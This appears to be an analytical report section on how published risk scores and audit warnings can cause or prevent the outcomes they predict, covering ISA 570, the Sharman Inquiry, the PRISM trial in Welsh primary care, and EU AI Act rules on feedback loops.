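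In April 2025, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised ISA 570, the international auditing standard on going concern, in response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' work. The new version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), so companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will first use it for their 2027 accounts, published in 2028. Every audit report will then have a section on going concern, even if the company is healthy. This is close to the routine reporting that the Sharman panel wanted, but the auditor must still decide whether to declare a material uncertainty.

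It is uncertain whether routine or graded disclosure reduces harm. The panel said only that its model might help, and grading might not. Suppose auditors warn about three firms whose risks of failure are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Lenders who see only a warning assume each firm has the average risk of 0.5. If they withdraw from each firm with a probability equal to the risk they perceive, they withdraw from 1.5 firms on average. Publishing the three figures doesn't change that average, since 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 is also 1.5, but it makes lenders less likely to withdraw from the safest firm and more likely to withdraw from the weakest.

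Lenders with a cut-off react differently. If they withdraw whenever the risk exceeds 0.4, all three firms lose their loans after a plain warning, but the safest firm keeps its loan if the warning is graded. If the cut-off is 0.6, no firm loses its loan after a plain warning, but the weakest firm does if the warning is graded.

The closest evidence is Enomoto and Asano's finding that even Japanese firms making the milder of two disclosures invested too little. This suggests that a milder grade may not be harmless, but it doesn't show how those firms would have fared if the only options had been a full warning or none. Countries that adopt the revised ISA 570 at different times may offer a better test, but the standard also changes how auditors investigate, so a difference in bankruptcies could not be attributed to disclosure alone. Grading the audit report also does little for a borrower whose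 loan covenant treats any doubt as a default.

### Limiting who sees a warning

The problem is most acute for banks, because depositors can withdraw their money at once. If a bank is surviving on emergency loans from the Bank of England, disclosing this at the wrong moment could destroy confidence in it. Some commentators told the Sharman Inquiry that such a bank and its auditor should inform only the regulators. The panel replied that this would put financial stability further ahead of investors' right to know the risks, and that Parliament or EU legislators should decide whether to make that change. Unless the law changed, directors or auditors who kept quiet would breach their duties.

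Anyone who deploys an AI risk score faces a similar choice. If the auditor in the worked example showed its forecast of 0.3 only to the firm's managers, the lenders would not react and the risk would stay at 0.3 instead of rising to 0.34.

But the lenders may need the warning. Suppose a firm with a 70 per cent risk of failure owes a bank $1 million. The bank could recover $800,000 by calling in the loan now. By waiting, it would recover the full amount if the firm survives and $400,000 if it fails, which averages $580,000. Hiding a true warning therefore costs the bank $220,000 on average. It also leaves the managers to act on the warning, and they may prefer to gamble on a recovery.

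### Limiting what a score triggers

Requiring a person to approve each action prevents a risk score from triggering it automatically. This helps only if the person has relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose a bank's model rejects 100 applicants, of whom 80 would have repaid and 20 would have defaulted. A well-informed reviewer who reverses half of the wrong rejections and a tenth of the right ones approves 40 applicants who would repay and 2 who would default. A reviewer who reverses half of all rejections at random also approves about 40 who would repay, but about 10 who would default. Review also takes time, which matters when a warning is correct and urgent.

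Another option is to make the action proportional to the score. In the earlier example of jobseekers, whose risk of long-term unemployment is 60 per cent without a training course and 30 per cent with it, a cut-off makes the retrained model's predictions alternate for ever. Suppose the employment service instead offers the course to a random share of the group equal to the predicted risk, p. The group's risk is then

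0.6(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.6 − 0.3p.

Retraining now settles at a fixed point of about 46 per cent. The forecasts are stable and accurate, but the jobseekers are slightly worse off than when the predictions alternated. At that time, the group received the course half the time and its average risk was 45 per cent. If the service could afford to give everyone the course, the risk would be 30 per cent.

### Attaching a remedy

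A warning is less likely to cause harm if help comes with it. Suppose a government guarantees part of the loans in the worked example, and this halves the chance that the lenders withdraw, whatever the forecast. The firm's risk becomes 0.1 + 0.4p. The fixed point, where the forecast is accurate, falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, well below the original baseline of 0.3.

The guarantee accounts for most of this reduction in risk. With a guarantee but no forecast, the risk would be 0.2, assuming the guarantee still halved withdrawals. The forecast is useful mainly for deciding which firms should get a guarantee. The government has to pay when a guaranteed firm fails, and guarantees may keep credit flowing to firms that should close, as lending by weak Japanese banks did in the 1990s.

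### Saying which risk the number describes

Whoever publishes a risk score should state whether it is the baseline risk, the risk under current practice or the risk under a particular response. Otherwise, a doctor may mistake a treated patient's low risk for a reason to stop treatment. But labeling a score doesn't stop lenders from reacting to it, even when they understand it correctly.

Estimating the risk separately for each response also requires data on responses that people rarely choose. If lenders withdraw from only 20 of 1,000 similar firms, and 18 of the 20 fail, the developer can estimate the risk of failure after a withdrawal only to within about 13 percentage points. If 98 of the other 980 fail, the developer can estimate the risk when lenders stay to within about 2 points. The estimate for withdrawal is less certain, but lenders may need it most because withdrawal does more damage.

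### Using separate models

When lenders use different models, a good borrower wrongly flagged by one model may still get a loan elsewhere, but so may a borrower who was correctly flagged. Suppose five lenders each use a model that identifies 90 per cent of the applicants who would default. If the models make independent mistakes, the chance that all five identify a particular defaulter is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so about 41 per cent of defaulters could get a loan from at least one lender. If all five lenders shared one such model, only 10 per cent could.

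Separate models may also be less accurate. If the five lenders divide their records equally instead of pooling them, random error in each model's estimates will be about 2.2 times as large. The models may still make the same mistakes if the lenders buy similar data and use similar methods. To check for this, a regulator would need to compare the models' decisions on the same applicants.

### Testing a warning by its effects

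A score's accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether any of these choices worked. A harmful score can still be accurate, as with the model that led a hospital to withhold radiotherapy. Offering the jobseekers' course by lottery, for example, leads to perfectly calibrated forecasts but leaves more people without work than giving it to everyone.

A better test compares outcomes for people with and without the score. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, did this in Wales with PRISM, a score that uses 37 variables to predict a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the following year. General practitioners (GPs) were supposed to help high-risk patients early to keep them out of hospital. If this had worked, the forecasts would have been self-defeating.

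The trial covered 230,099 patients at 32 practices. The researchers sorted the practices into 11 clusters and randomised the order in which the clusters received the software. All the practices started without it and eventually got it. This design, called a stepped wedge, let the researchers compare practices that had the software with practices still waiting for it, and so separate its effect from seasonal changes and longer trends. It suits organisations that are unwilling to deny anyone a new tool permanently.

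PRISM ranked patients about as well as similar tools, with an AUC of 0.749. But emergency admissions did not fall.

| Outcome, per person per year | Average without PRISM | Adjusted difference with PRISM | Adjusted difference on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | +0.005 | +0.011 |
| Emergency department visits | 0.36 | +0.006 | +0.030 |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | +0.035 | +0.055 |
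| Days in hospital | 0.79 | −0.010 | +0.029 |
| Health service cost | £1,535 | +£76 | n/a |

The first row shows five extra emergency admissions a year per 1,000 people, or about 3 per cent of the rate without PRISM. (The paper's headline figure of 1 per cent matches the log scale.) The software and training cost 11 pence per person in the first year, but the extra care raised total costs by £76. The researchers found no difference in deaths. Patients who answered a survey reported better physical health but were slightly less satisfied with their care.

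Snooks and colleagues suggest that the score and the payments for reviewing high-risk patients alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send people to hospital. If so, forecasts of admission helped to cause admissions. Some of those patients may have needed to go. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, so admissions can rise when nobody has become sicker, which makes deaths and quality of life better measures of harm.

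The trial can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the payments. Practices were paid throughout, but didn't have to identify and review high-risk patients until they had the software. The practices were also volunteers, 42 per cent of those invited.

In the two highest-risk groups, the adjusted number of admissions fell slightly on the ordinary scale but rose on the log scale, which gives less weight to patients with very many admissions. For example, if one patient goes from no admissions to two and another goes from ten to six, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the average of ln(1 + admissions) rises from 1.20 to 1.52. The trial is therefore good evidence that PRISM did not greatly reduce admissions overall, but weaker evidence that it increased them among the patients it was meant to help.

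### Keeping records of forecasts and responses

To explain a result like this, researchers need to know who saw each score and what they did next. The PRISM software recorded only 260 log-ins, about eight per practice, but these missed much of the score's influence. According to interviews, most practices had printed lists of high-risk patients, mainly for work linked to the payments. A useful record would include the score, the model version, everyone who received the score in any form, and the action that followed. It would also include people whose scores led to no action.

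The Sharman Inquiry found a related gap in auditing, where the UK published few investigations of major corporate collapses. It recommended that the FRC study them more systematically. Such studies could show how lenders and suppliers reacted to a warning. But studying only collapses would leave out firms that recovered after a warning, which could make warnings look more dangerous than they are.

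Records also become less informative once everyone has the score. After the last practice in a stepped wedge trial receives the software, no untreated group remains for comparison. If the developers update the model, they need to stagger the release of the new version or withhold some scores to find out whether its effects have changed.

### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment, law enforcement, medical devices and decisions about individuals' credit. If these systems keep learning after release, their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

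The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to check their data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also act on what they find. *Article 72* requires them to monitor how a system performs after release, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. This monitoring could cover two banks whose models affect each other's borrowers.

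The rule on loops does not directly cover a model that developers train once and never update. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that developers of such models may still have to deal with loops, because Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a loop can reduce it. But this argument fails when a self-fulfilling forecast looks as accurate as before or more so, as the radiotherapy model's did. Monitoring under Article 72 might also miss the harm, because it mainly checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and does not require a comparison with patients who had no score.

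The duties in Articles 10 and 15 also do not yet apply. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, explains that they were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers would use to comply were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as education and individual credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

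Systems already in use on those dates will generally be covered only if their designs later change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that released a credit score in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would therefore not have to comply. A score that predicts company bankruptcies would probably fall outside the credit category, because that category covers only individuals.
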